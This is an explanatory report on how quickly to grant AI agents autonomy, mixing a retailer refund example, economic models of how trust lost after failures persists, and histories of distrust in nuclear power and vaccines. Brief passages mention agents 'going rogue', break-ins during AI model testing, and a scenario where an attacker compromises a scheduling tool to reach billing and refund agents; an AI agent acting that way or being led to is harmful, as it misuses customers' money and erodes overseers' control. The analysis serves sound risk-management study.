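# How fast to deploy autonomous AI agents when early failures can permanently damage trust

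## The decision: how much freedom to give AI agents, and how soon

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software or machines to reach a goal, whereas a simple chatbot only answers questions. Agents write and run code, update databases and pay out money. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's digital industry authority, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition, but most accounts describe a system that plans, decides and acts over several steps with some independence. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do alone, and how soon. Agents have already failed in public, and a customer who has a bad experience with an early agent may refuse a later, better one.

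Suppose an online retailer has an agent that answers customers' messages. It looks up orders, explains the returns policy and drafts refunds, which an employee must approve. The managers are deciding whether to let the agent issue refunds and change customers' accounts without approval. The technology for this is already on sale. AWS's *Amazon Connect introduces agentic self-service* (2025) described a voice agent that greets a caller by name, looks up the order and processes the refund. A year later, *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) reported that AWS had extended the service so that the agent verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item arrived, generates a return address and refunds the customer. It calls in a person only when the refund exceeds the company's preset limit or the case needs human judgment. A retailer that buys this service still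 has to choose that limit, which could range from zero dollars, so that an employee is involved in every case, to $5,000, so that the agent handles nearly all of them alone.

### More use and more freedom

The retailer can expand its agent in scale or in autonomy. Scale is how widely people use an agent, measured in users, tasks or runs. Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person's approval. The pace of deployment is how fast a company increases each, and it can increase one quickly while leaving the other unchanged. For example, the retailer could offer the agent to every customer tomorrow but still have an employee approve each refund, or it could let the agent pay refunds unsupervised but only for fifty customers.

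Giving an agent more work and giving it more autonomy carry different risks. Suppose the agent makes a serious mistake once in 1,000 refunds. At 200 refunds a week, it makes roughly one such mistake every five weeks, but at 20,000 a week it makes about twenty every week, and a customer might post any of them online. More autonomy lets more mistakes reach customers before an employee notices, even if the total number of mistakes stays the same.

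In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They can require a very capable agent to consult its user before each action, or let a weak one run alone on a narrow task. The paper defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. If the user is an employee of the retailer, an operator processes the refund and asks the agent for help along the way. An approver steps in only at critical points, such as a payment above the limit. An observer approves nothing but can monitor the agent and switch it off in an emergency. The AWS product with its refund limit is at the approver level. IMDA also distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its freedom to choose its own steps. An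 agent that must follow a strict script still has a great deal of power if it has write access to every customer account.

Few companies had given AI agents much freedom by late 2025. Dev Rishi, who runs AI at the security company Rubrik, spent four months talking to executives at 180 companies. He found that about half were experimenting with prototypes, 25% were turning prototypes into working systems, 13% were scaling them across the company, and 12% had not begun, according to *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025). None had reached full autonomy. Rishi named security and governance as the main obstacle, but his employer sells both, so his diagnosis deserves less weight than his count.

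A company that wants to move gradually can use standard tools such as pilots, staged rollouts and gates. A pilot is a limited deployment meant mainly for learning, which the company can end without much loss. A staged rollout increases scale or autonomy in steps, each conditional on the results of the last. A gate is the test an agent must pass before the next stage begins. For the retailer, a pilot might cover 200 refunds under $50, and the gate might be a maximum number of serious errors among them.

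Users also give agents more autonomy on their own, without a formal checkpoint. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions on Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving its actions in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers, which suggests that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. Anthropic interprets the trend as steadily growing trust, but some of it may have other causes. The product requires manual approval by default, so part of the change is people adjusting their settings, and anyone who disliked the agent had probably left long before session 750.

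### What cannot be undone

Two different things can make a deployment decision irreversible, and they call for different precautions.

One is a harm or a dependence that nobody can reverse. For example, the agent might pay a fraudster who empties the bank account within the hour, or send a customer's new address to a violent former partner. IMDA counts reversibility as a factor in how risky a use is, and notes that a change becomes hard to reverse when it sets off further obligations, such as a contract or a sale. Dependence builds more slowly. If the retailer lets its refund staff go and the remaining employees forget the procedure, nobody can do the work if the agent is switched off.

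IMDA's case study of Dayos, which sells business automation, shows one way to manage this risk. Dayos replaced its own IT help-desk system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. Before the switch, it scored each type of request on how serious a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles password resets and similar requests, 60% of the total, on its own, with an audit every two weeks. Another 30% need an engineer's approval. The agent does not handle the last 10%, which includes security changes.

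Trust may also be lost permanently. Trust here means users' willingness to adopt an agent and let it act unchecked, as shown by their behavior as well as their survey answers. Suppose the retailer's agent spends a weekend refunding the wrong people and a newspaper picks up the story. This is a public failure, one that becomes widely known and changes how people outside the deployment judge the technology. The retailer switches the agent off on Monday and has corrected every account by Wednesday, so the damage is slight by the Dayos criteria. But customers may now insist on a human for years, even when the retailer offers them a much better agent. Whereas dependence makes a deployment hard to stop, lost trust makes it hard to restart. The retailer can switch the agent off within minutes, but thousands of people have to change their minds before it can bring an agent back.

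Figures on how many agent actions are reversible cover only half of the problem. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that its customers had built and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic's own model classified the actions, and it could not always distinguish real ones from simulated ones. Even if the figure is right, it counts only actions that nobody can undo. A $20 refund to the wrong person is easy to correct, so it counts as reversible. Ten thousand such refunds in one night would also count as reversible, but they could still damage trust in the agent.

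### Learning from a pilot

The retailer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a good pilot should reassure it. The rule starts with a prior, which is the retailer's belief before the pilot, and updates it according to how likely the pilot's results would be under each hypothesis.

Say the managers think there is a 70% chance that the agent is sound, making a serious error once in 1,000 refunds, and a 30% chance that it is flawed, making one in every 100. (The numbers are invented.) They run the pilot of 200 refunds and find no serious errors. A sound agent would get through 200 refunds cleanly with probability 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 0.819. A flawed one would manage it with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.134. The updated belief that the agent is sound is then

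0.7 × 0.819 / (0.7 × 0.819 + 0.3 × 0.134) ≈ 0.93.

One serious error in the pilot would instead have lowered the belief from 70% to about 59%, and two would have lowered it to about 12%. A single error is therefore weak evidence against the agent, but a second is strong evidence. The calculation assumes that the pilot resembles later cases, which is doubtful for refunds because the first 200 cases will not include fraudsters who later discover that the agent pays out easily.

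The expected value of a choice is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a full launch gains $2 million with a sound agent and loses $10 million with a flawed one, its expected value is minus $1.6 million at the prior belief of 70% and about plus $1.2 million after the clean pilot. The pilot is valuable because its result can change whether a full launch is worthwhile, and economists have ways to estimate the value of learning before committing.

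### Who sets the pace

Several parties control how fast agents are deployed. Developers build the agents and choose their default settings. Companies such as the retailer decide where to use them and with what limits, and regulators set conditions or forbid some uses.

A developer earns money as agents spread, learns from failures across all of its customers, and can absorb one retailer's embarrassment more easily than the retailer can. But its view of those failures is limited. Anthropic could not link separate requests from its business customers into whole agent sessions, or tell whether staff reviewed an agent's work afterwards. The retailer saves on wages and spares its customers time on hold, but the refunds go out in its name. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) limits an agent's freedom to the accountability that the organisation is prepared to accept, whatever the agent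 can do. That is a sensible rule for the retailer's managers, though they may find it hard to apply. On the panel that Gerut covered, an executive at the home-improvement chain Lowe's said that responsibility for an agent's mistake is hard to trace.

Regulators answer for harm to people who never chose the agent. They also have an incentive to be cautious, because the public is more likely to notice a scandal they allowed than a benefit they delayed. But not every rule slows deployment. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), from 1 January 2027 businesses in California must try to connect customers with a person within 15 minutes or else call them back. The retailer could still let its agent pay refunds alone, but it would have to keep enough staff to take over, which would also limit how much it can depend on the agent.

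All of this concerns the pace of deployment, meaning how widely and freely people use existing agents. Different people control the pace of development, at which laboratories produce more capable models. The retailer can keep its refund limit at zero through three generations of models. Anthropic found signs of a deployment overhang, its term for models being able to handle more freedom than people give them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the very longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code grew smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45, without jumps when new models came out. Slow deployment does not prevent every failure. The mid-2026 break-ins that TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) recounts happened while AI companies were testing their models, so no retailer's caution would have stopped them.

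### Going slowly and going quickly

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, to increase access and autonomy in phases, and to take autonomy back after failures. The agencies put resilience and reversibility ahead of efficiency until security practices and tests mature. In one of their scenarios, which is close to the retailer's position, an attacker compromises a scheduling tool attached to a customer-support agent and uses it to reach the agents that handle billing and refunds. The agencies are worried about security, but the risk to trust is another reason to go slowly. Kathleen Peters of the credit-reporting company Experian told Gerut's panel that she expects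 agents to go rogue in unexpected ways, leading to headlines, reputational damage and more regulation. If one such scandal could close the market for years, a delay of a few months seems worth accepting.

People who want to move quickly can point out that tests miss some faults, which the cautious side also accepts. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners concede that current tests only partly capture real conditions of use. IMDA recommends a gradual rollout because nobody can anticipate every risk, and Anthropic reports that testing before release could not have revealed many of its findings. If some faults appear only in use, waiting won't remove them, and the retailer will meet them whenever it launches. The slower option of having employees approve every action is also less safe than it looks. An employee who approves hundreds of refunds a day starts to click without reading.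 IMDA warns of this alert fatigue, and Anthropic argues that compulsory approval of every action would add friction without necessarily adding safety. Anthropic sells agents and has an interest in that conclusion, but IMDA, which has no such interest, also considers continuous human oversight of everything impractical at scale.

Delay also withholds benefits from people. AI tools cut the time that L'Oréal's customer service spends on a case by 64%, according to PYMNTS's *L’Oréal Cuts Customer Service Time 64% With AI* (2026). An adviser who used to click through about 15 screens over 10 minutes to issue one discount code now types a prompt. At least some of the gain came from giving an employee a faster tool, which did not require letting an agent act unchecked. The same is true of the assistants that Lowe's gave its 250,000 store associates. A retailer that delays all use of agents gives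 up such savings, but it gives up less if it delays only unsupervised refunds, because it then only has to keep paying employees to approve refunds and have customers wait a few minutes for approval.

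## Why users may never return after a failure

A customer who insists on a human employee after one bad refund may simply have stopped collecting the evidence that would change her mind. Economists and computer scientists have studied this problem for half a century, mostly for consumer products, and their models help predict when a loss of trust will last. The models also distinguish between two kinds of exit that look the same from outside. An exit is justified if the agent is worse than the alternative, and mistaken if the agent is better but the customer no longer sees how well it performs.

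### Leaving cuts off the evidence

The simplest model is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Each lever pays out at its own fixed but unknown rate, and the player learns about a lever only by pulling it. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applied the idea to a seller who can find out what customers will pay only by trying different prices. The seller's best policy includes some experimenting. But as *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* (Loginova and Taylor, 2006) explains, the seller may still never learn what customers will pay, because each experiment gives up profit from the price that currently looks better.

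The retailer's customer has the same problem when she chooses between the refund agent and a human. Suppose an employee resolves 80% of cases, a good agent resolves 90% and a bad one 50%. The customer thinks there is an 80% chance that this agent is good, so she expects it to succeed 82% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5). That is slightly more often than the employee, so she tries it. If it fails, Bayes' rule lowers her belief that it is good to 44%, and she now expects it to succeed only 68% of the time. She asks for a human from then on. Because she no longer uses the agent, she learns nothing more about it and her belief stays at 44%. She would keep using it after a failure only if it had first succeeded at least three times in a row. If the agent is in fact good, 27% of customers like her leave within their first three tries (1 − 0.9³), even though it would resolve their cases more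 often than the employee.

A customer who leaves after a failed first try is reasoning correctly. Of every 100 such customers, an average of 56 have used a bad agent and are right to leave. The other 44 are wrong to leave, but they can't find that out from their own experience. A customer who looked further ahead would tolerate a few more failures to learn more about the agent, but like Rothschild's seller, she might still give up too soon.

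Even when customers can learn from each other's reviews, they may abandon the better product after early failures. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) studies customers who arrive one after another, see all earlier outcomes and choose between two products for their own benefit. With some probability, all but a few choose the worse product, because an unlucky early run puts people off the better one and later customers, seeing the same record, have no reason to try it. This risk shrinks quickly as customers give uncertain products more benefit of the doubt, though it does not disappear. A small share of optimists helps a great deal, since they keep trying the neglected product and everyone else sees the results. Under strong assumptions, variety among customers can have the same effect, because some always have their own reasons to use that product.

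People usually try an AI tool more than once, so *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models users who each get several attempts. It covers different ways of judging those attempts. Someone writing a CV may keep the best of five drafts, while someone using a car's autopilot cannot tolerate one crash. In every version of the main model, the group could still get stuck on the worse option, however many attempts each user had. The paper concludes that somebody outside the group has to arrange the exploration, as a company does when it recruits people for a pilot.

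Users who wrongly give up on an agent also skew opinion against it, because they stay away and don't discover their error, while people who overrate it keep using it and discover theirs. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after the cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. They found that it biases people against new and risky options in particular.

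The effect can occur even if people only cut back their use. In an example from Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024), a person twice tries something whose payoffs average zero, with a standard deviation of 1. If her first two results average above zero, she tries it ten more times, and otherwise only once more. Suppose the first two average +1. Ten more results, averaging about zero, bring her final average down to about 0.17 (2/12). If the first two average −1, one more result brings it up only to about −0.67 (−2/3). Across all such people, the mean final average is −0.141, and 58.7% end up with a negative opinion of something neutral. The bias fades as people gather more results. Denrell also considers people who use Bayes' rule and so allow for small samples. Their beliefs are right on average, but most of them still underestimate the option, while a minority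 overestimates it by more.

A survey in which most of the retailer's customers rate the agent below a human is therefore weaker evidence against it than it looks. But correcting the bias has a drawback. Denrell and March note that people who adapt slowly or forget bad experiences are more willing to try risky and new things, but also more likely to persist with bad ones. Similarly, a campaign to win customers back to the refund agent could lead them to keep using it if the agent were still faulty.

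### Waiting for someone else to go first

A patient customer may wait for other people to take the risk first. *Innovation adoption by forward-looking social learners* (Frick and Ishii, 2024) models such customers, with elective surgery as one example. A new product is either good, worth +1 to anyone who adopts it, or bad, worth −1. Everyone starts with the same belief p₀ that it is good. Each person gets chances to adopt at random times. At each chance, she can adopt irreversibly or wait for the next one, and she prefers benefits that come sooner. If she believes the product is good with probability p, adopting is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so nobody adopts when p is below 1/2.

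In the version most relevant here, all news is bad news. The news comes as breakdowns, which are failures that become public, such as a serious complication from an unsafe operation. Only a bad product can have a breakdown, so a single one proves the product is bad, and nobody adopts it again. Breakdowns come faster when more people are adopting, and outside testers such as watchdog agencies can also reveal them.

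As long as no breakdown occurs, people grow more confident. Let X, the cumulative exposure, be the average number of breakdowns that a bad product would have had by now. Belief is then

p = p₀ / (p₀ + (1 − p₀) × e^(−X)).

The term e^(−X) is the probability that a bad product would have reached this point without a breakdown. If the initial belief that the product is good, p₀, is 0.5 and X reaches 2, that probability is about 0.135, and belief rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.135), or about 0.88. If X is only 0.2, belief rises to just 0.55. X stays small when few people use the product, so even a year without a breakdown may then raise belief only slightly.

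Adoption can go through three phases. In the first, nobody adopts because belief in the technology is too low, and people learn only from outside testers. In the second, some people adopt when they get the chance, while others free-ride by waiting to see what happens to the adopters. In the third, everyone adopts at the first opportunity.

Free-riding lasts as long as the expected gain from waiting a little longer equals the loss from delay. By waiting, a person may see a breakdown and avoid a loss of 1. The chance of this is the probability that the product is bad, 1 − p, times the rate at which a bad product would break down. Waiting also delays a benefit worth 2p − 1, so she loses r(2p − 1) at a discount rate of r. If everyone adopted, a bad product would break down so soon that each person would rather wait, but if nobody adopted, there would be no breakdowns to wait for. In equilibrium,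 just enough people adopt to make the rest indifferent between adopting and waiting.

This balance produces the S-shaped curve that researchers have documented for many innovations. As people grow more confident that the product is good, they lose more by waiting and are less likely to be saved from a bad product, so they keep waiting only if news arrives faster. With a discount rate of 10% a year and no outside testers, a bad product would have to break down at a rate of 0.05 a year to keep people indifferent between adopting and waiting at a belief of 0.6, and at a rate of 0.63 at a belief of 0.88. The higher rate requires about thirteen times as many new adopters a month. Adoption accelerates until too few people remain for their experience to be worth waiting for. Everyone left then adopts at the first chance, and growth slows as fewer people remain.

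Free-riding can produce an S-shaped adoption curve, but in other models contagion or differences between consumers produce the same shape. A slow start is therefore ambiguous. Customers who avoid the retailer's agent in its first months may distrust it, or they may think it is probably good and be waiting for others to test it.

When experience is easier to share, more people wait. Suppose a new review site doubles the chance that an adopter's experience becomes public. If the market already had a phase in which only some people adopt, the site lowers the share who have adopted once adoption begins, whether the product is good or bad. The average person gains nothing, which Frick and Ishii call a saturation effect. Adoption begins at the same date and with the same belief as before, and people are then indifferent between adopting and waiting, so their expected benefit is unchanged. For a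 time people learn more slowly, because many are still waiting when everyone would otherwise have been adopting. An unusually impatient person is worse off. The site would help people if they could agree on who adopts first.

The evidence for the saturation effect comes from studies of farming and is only broadly consistent with the effect. Frick and Ishii cite a study from Mozambique in which farmers who knew many adopters of a new crop could be less likely to adopt it early. Another study found that farmers experimented more in India's rice-growing regions than in its wheat-growing regions. Plots in the rice-growing regions differ so much that neighbours' results are less useful.

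It is reasonable to assume that only bad news spreads about refunds, since people don't post about a refund that arrived on time. The assumption is less suitable when successes attract the attention, as when a coding agent finishes a week's work overnight. If only good news spreads, people have no reason to wait for it while adopting is worthwhile, because it would only confirm their choice. They adopt at every opportunity until a certain date, then stop if no success has been reported, so the product can lose its users without ever failing.

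### What early users are worth to everyone else

*Gradual learning from incremental actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) explains why people wait longer than is good for the group. In their model, everyone who adopts keeps producing noisy evidence, so the number of past adopters determines how fast the public learns. One person among thousands barely affects that number, and her own evidence arrives after she has committed, too late for her to use. It would help people who have yet to decide, but they do not pay her for it. She therefore considers what she could learn by waiting and ignores what others could learn if she adopted.

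Their formula gives how confident the next person must be that the technology is good before she adopts it. In one of their numerical settings, when a tenth of the population has adopted, she gains 0.9 if the technology is good and loses 0.5 if it is bad. If she expected no further evidence, she would adopt at any confidence above 36%. Because she does expect more, she waits until she is 67% confident. If the evidence is half as noisy, she waits until she is 85% confident, so better information about a product makes each person less willing to help produce that information by adopting.

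A planner maximizing total benefit would start adoption earlier than individuals acting on their own. Laiho and colleagues find that when belief is low and few people have adopted, the planner wants more adopters than would be best if nobody could learn from them, because many undecided people could benefit from the evidence. Once belief is high and fewer people have yet to adopt, the planner becomes more cautious and prefers to let information accumulate. Individuals are always at least as cautious as the planner. The gap is widest when the evidence is precise. As the noise vanishes, a population guided by the planner learns the truth almost at once, while a population of free-riders still learns slowly.

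This is a good argument for deploying agents faster than users would choose on their own, but even within the model, the planner's path tends to leave more people stuck with the technology if it turns out to be bad. The model also omits the danger that concerns the retailer. An adopter affects others only through the information she produces, so her bad experience never damages a later, better product. If a public failure can cause that damage, the best early pace may be slower than the planner's, though the theory does not establish how much slower.

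A large company can act partly as the planner does, because it earns money from later customers who learn from early ones. For example, the retailer could promise to compensate anyone whose refund the agent gets wrong. If that cuts the loss from 0.5 to 0.1 in the numerical example above, the next person will adopt at a belief of 29% instead of 67%.

### When the product can change

Both models assume that adoption is permanent. That is roughly true of surgery, but a customer can let an agent handle one refund and ask for a human the next time. Laiho and colleagues call irreversibility a crucial assumption and note that models with fully reversible choices reach significantly different conclusions. Customers who can back out have less reason to wait for others to try the agent first, but they can also leave after a public failure, so the retailer may lose existing users as well as new ones.

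People who work with agents every day may find it harder to stop using them. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models people whose skills fade as they rely on AI. This skill loss does not change the point at which they adopt AI, but it affects whether they can return to working without it. They might keep using an agent after a scandal because they can no longer do the job alone. Lasting rejection therefore seems more likely among the retailer's customers, who can turn to an employee, than among programmers who depend on a coding agent.

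A single failure rarely proves that an agent is bad, since good agents also make mistakes, but an early failure can end adoption of an agent that would have survived the same failure later. Suppose a good agent has public failures at a tenth of the rate of a bad one, and people's belief that the agent is good starts at 0.6. If a failure comes when X is 2, belief falls from about 0.90 to 0.48. That is below even odds, so without outside testers adoption stops permanently, just as it would if the failure had proved the agent bad. If the same failure comes when X is 4, belief falls from about 0.98 to 0.85, and people can continue adopting the agent.

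Launching slowly does not remove this danger by itself, because failures depend on how much the agent is used. If the agent processes refunds at half the pace, the failure comes after about twice as many months but the same number of refunds, so the agent has built up no more of a track record by then. A slow launch helps if the developer uses the extra time to find and repair faults, or if failures in a small deployment stay out of the news.

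Frick and Ishii's model assumes that the product never changes, and of its assumptions this one fits agents worst. In the model only a bad product breaks down, so everyone who refuses it afterwards is right, and ending adoption permanently loses no value. The retailer, however, can repair its agent or replace it with a better one. Customers who still refuse it then are making a mistake, even if they were right to leave. The persistence of trust loss, written φ, is the share of an agent's later value that is lost because users stay away after a public failure. It is 0 if they come back fully and 1 if they never do. After a real repair, φ stays high only if users cannot verify the repair, judge all agents as a single group, or no longer check whether agents have improved.

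Independent testing matters because the retailer will say that it has fixed the agent whether or not it has. Suppose the repaired agent is a new product in Frick and Ishii's model, and the public thinks there is a 30% chance that the repair worked. If no outside body tests the agent, nobody uses it, no evidence appears, and belief stays at 30% forever. If a watchdog runs tests that would expose a bad agent about once a year on average, each month without a failed test raises belief a little. In a large market with a discount rate of 10%, the first customers return when belief reaches 92%, after about 3.2 years. If the tests would expose a bad agent about twice a year, the wait falls to about two years.

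Schaar and Zhang found in *A dynamic model of certification and reputation* (2015) that, without certification, learning through reputation can get stuck and force high-quality sellers out of the market. But certificates cost money, and in *Dynamic Certification and Reputation for Quality*, Marinovic, Skrzypacz and Varas (2018) describe traps in which firms certify too often and lose much of the benefit. They suggest that an industry standard can help firms avoid this.

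If customers cannot see a repair, the company may also have little reason to make one. In *Reputation for Quality*, Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2013) model a firm whose quality depends on its own investment and whose reputation is the market's belief about that quality. In their January 2010 working paper, a firm's incentive to invest rises with its reputation when customers learn from bad news. A trusted firm invests to avoid a breakdown that would badly damage its reputation, while a distrusted firm has little left to lose. Distrust could then last because it is correct, since the agent stays bad if customers stay away and the retailer stops spending on it.

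Even a repair that everyone can verify may not help if users see all agents as alike. *Innovation Diffusion among Case-based Decision-makers* (Leung, 2023) models people who judge a product by remembered experiences, their own and other people's, rather than by Bayes' rule. Each experience counts as its payoff minus the standard the person expects, weighted by how similar the other product is and how similar the other person is. Suppose a customer rates service from 0 to 10 and expects a 6. Human employees have always given her a 6, which counts as zero. The old agent gave her a 1, which counts as −5. If she sees the new agent as 90% similar to the old one, it starts at −4.5, and if she sees it as 10% similar, it starts at −0.5. A friend's 9 for the new agent adds 1.5 if she gives a friend's experience half the weight of her own. It would therefore take four such friends to persuade her to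 use the new agent at 90% similarity, but only one at 10%. She may also see other companies' agents as similar to the one that failed, so that one firm's failure hurts them all.

Some users no longer look at evidence that would persuade them to accept a repaired agent. In Leung's model, people with low standards may never switch to a better product because they are content with the one they have. Likewise, a customer who is satisfied with the human employees has no reason to read an audit of the agent. She might still reconsider if she saw other people using the agent. *Would I regret being different?* (2025) reviews research which found that watching others use AI raised adoption more than learning how accurate it was.

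The retailer can look for signs of each in its own records and in a few questions to former users.

| Why users stay away | Signs that this is the reason | Signs that it is not |
|---|---|---|
| They cannot verify the repair | They ask what has changed and get no figures. Companies that can test the agent on their own records return, while consumers do not. | Former users know about an outside test, believe its result and still stay away. |
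| They judge all agents as one kind | Use of rival agents falls in the same weeks. People cite another company's failure, or cannot say whose it was. | Users leave for a rival's agent. |
| They have stopped looking | Almost no former user has tried the agent since the repair. Those who get it by chance, for example at night when no employee is available, go on using it afterwards. | Former users try it now and then, or follow reviews and wait. |

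To find out whether customers are right to stay away, the retailer needs results from people who did not select themselves. It could randomly choose customers who ask for a human and invite them to try the repaired agent, with an employee ready to step in, until the agent has handled 1,000 refunds. An agent that makes one serious error per 100 refunds would make about ten in this trial, while one that errs once per 1,000 would make about one. The trial would miss rarer faults. If the agent does worse than employees on similar cases, the customers were right, and winning them back would harm them. If it does better and they keep using it, they were wrong to stay away and did so for lack of evidence. The retailer cannot fix the reluctance of customers who may see that the agent works well but still prefer to deal with a person.

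## How long distrust lasted after failures of nuclear power, vaccines and gene therapy

Theory explains why customers might refuse a repaired agent, but the retailer can't use it to predict how many will refuse, or for how many years. Nuclear power, several vaccines and gene therapy offer some evidence, because all have had public failures, most of them long enough ago to see who came back. Estimating φ, the persistence of trust loss, also requires a guess about how widely people would have used the technology if nothing had gone wrong. For nuclear power, the estimate depends almost entirely on that guess.

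### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, melted down and exploded. It burned in the open air and released radioactive material for about nine days. Few pollsters asked about nuclear power at the time, but in Finland the share of people with a positive view of it fell from 35% to 22%. The number of working reactors worldwide had climbed steeply since 1960, but it levelled off after 1986.

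In a preliminary study, *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024) estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants over the next 38 years. They compared the yearly growth in the number of working reactors before and after the accident in the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. Growth was lower afterwards by 0.301 reactors per country per year, which comes to about 389 over 34 countries and 38 years. They also used satellite data to estimate how much the air in the nearest city improves when a plant opens, and converted this into about 816,000 years of life saved per plant, or 318 million for all the missing plants. They caution against taking the total literally, and they could not estimate how many lives were saved by having fewer reactors that might melt down. The 389 is also a count of reactors, but they multiplied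 it by a benefit per plant, and many plants have several reactors.

The figure of 389 assumes that every country would have kept adding reactors at its average rate from before 1986. For the United States and Britain, the study extended the earlier trend, which gave 173 and 40 missing plants. The study compares growth before and after Chernobyl without a control group of unaffected countries, so it attributes to the accident anything else that slowed construction worldwide after 1986. The result also depends heavily on the statistical model. The drop in growth is 0.683 reactors a year when Makarin and colleagues allow for national income, and 0.609 when they allow each country its own trend. The same multiplication would then give about 880 or 790 missing reactors, compared with the 441 that exist worldwide.

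The timing also casts doubt on how much of the drop Chernobyl caused. A reactor takes many years to build, so one that a power company decided against in the summer of 1986 would have opened in the 1990s. If Chernobyl mainly frightened companies out of ordering reactors, the number in operation should have levelled off years later, but it levelled off at once. Some companies may have abandoned half-built plants or closed working ones, but more likely much of the drop came from decisions made in the 1970s.

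*The effect of TMI on the electric grid* (Poberejsky and Gex, 2024) cites a finding that 40% of American reactor cancellations came before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. Costs were overrunning, and demand for electricity was growing too slowly to need all the plants on order. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, the US Atomic Energy Commission projected in 1974 that the country would need the equivalent of 3,000 large reactors by 2016, but about 500 would have covered its average consumption. The article also reports that the world opened about 20 reactors a year in the 15 years before Chernobyl and about four a year five years after it. It describes the accident as one of several causes.

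Poberejsky and Gex attribute a shortfall of about 200 American reactors to Three Mile Island. They estimated it with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other countries chosen to represent the United States without the accident. Makarin and colleagues attribute a shortfall of 173 reactors to Chernobyl. Most of the reactors in the two estimates must be the same, so the accidents cannot each be fully responsible for them. Makarin and colleagues point out that the American fleet kept growing after 1979, but builders had started the added reactors before Three Mile Island, so the growth is weak evidence that the accident did little harm.

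Distrust can raise the cost of nuclear power, so high costs don't rule out distrust as a reason nuclear power stopped. *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants* (2020) found that nuclear plants cost more to build in American states with stronger environmental politics, while coal plants did not. Protesters can delay a plant, and regulators can change the requirements halfway through construction. Once fewer companies build reactors, fewer workers know how, which raises the cost of the next reactor. If half of the slowdown would have happened without Chernobyl, the estimate of 389 falls to about 195, but no study has established the right fraction. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) found only a handful of statistical studies of how accidents affected nuclear policy and construction.

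The better evidence in Makarin and colleagues' study is about those who benefited from continued fear of nuclear power. Before Chernobyl, members of the US Congress who received more money from fossil-fuel companies were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. Afterwards, the same members voted against it more often the more of this money they had received, especially on close votes. Fossil-fuel companies also raised their political donations by about 40% relative to other companies in the 1986 election cycle, though that estimate is only marginally significant. Newspapers that depended more on fossil-fuel advertising printed more articles against nuclear power in the months after the accident.

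After Chernobyl, British Labour members of Parliament who were sponsored by miners' unions each gave about one extra anti-nuclear speech every eight months, compared with other members. They did not talk more about health or clean water, so a general concern for safety probably doesn't explain the increase. This makes it plausible that nuclear power's competitors prolonged the distrust, but the study does not estimate how many plants they stopped.

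Most existing plants stayed open. Democracies had built most of the world's reactors, and after Chernobyl the average age of their reactors rose by almost four years relative to other countries. Newer designs are expected to have 3 to 60 core accidents per 100 million reactor-years, compared with about 1,000 for the older ones. By refusing new reactors, these countries relied on old ones for longer. φ was therefore close to zero for plants already running and may have been close to 1 for new ones.

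Public opinion on nuclear power has changed faster than reactors can be built. Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010. Support was 44% in 2016, five years after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, and 61% in 2025. *Geospatial Dynamics of Online Attention to Nuclear Power in Japan* (2026) cites a poll of nearly 25,000 people in 42 countries that also found lower acceptance after Fukushima. Nuclear power supplied about a third of Europe's electricity in 1990 and now supplies about 15%. Fortune's *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran war pushes world toward nuclear again* (2026) reports that European leaders now want to expand it, mainly because they fear depending on imported fuel. New reactors would take years to supply electricity even if all Europeans trusted them.

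### Pakistan after a sham vaccination campaign

In 2011 the CIA was trying to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It recruited a Pakistani doctor to run a hepatitis B vaccination campaign in the city, hoping to collect DNA from the children in the compound. The Guardian exposed the scheme on 11 July 2011, two months after American forces killed bin Laden. The Pakistani Taliban already claimed that polio vaccine was a plot to sterilise Muslims, and they could now cite a real vaccination campaign that had been used for spying.

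Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (2022), in *In Vaccines We Trust*, measured the effect with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how much two groups changed over the same period. They compared vaccination rates among children born after the exposure with rates among children who had already passed the usual age for a first dose, then checked whether the gap was wider in districts where Islamist parties had more support, since parents there were more likely to hear and believe the Taliban's claims. Vaccination fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th.

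The fall across Pakistan as a whole could have been larger or smaller than these figures. If the news had put off parents equally everywhere, the effect would not have shown up in the comparison.

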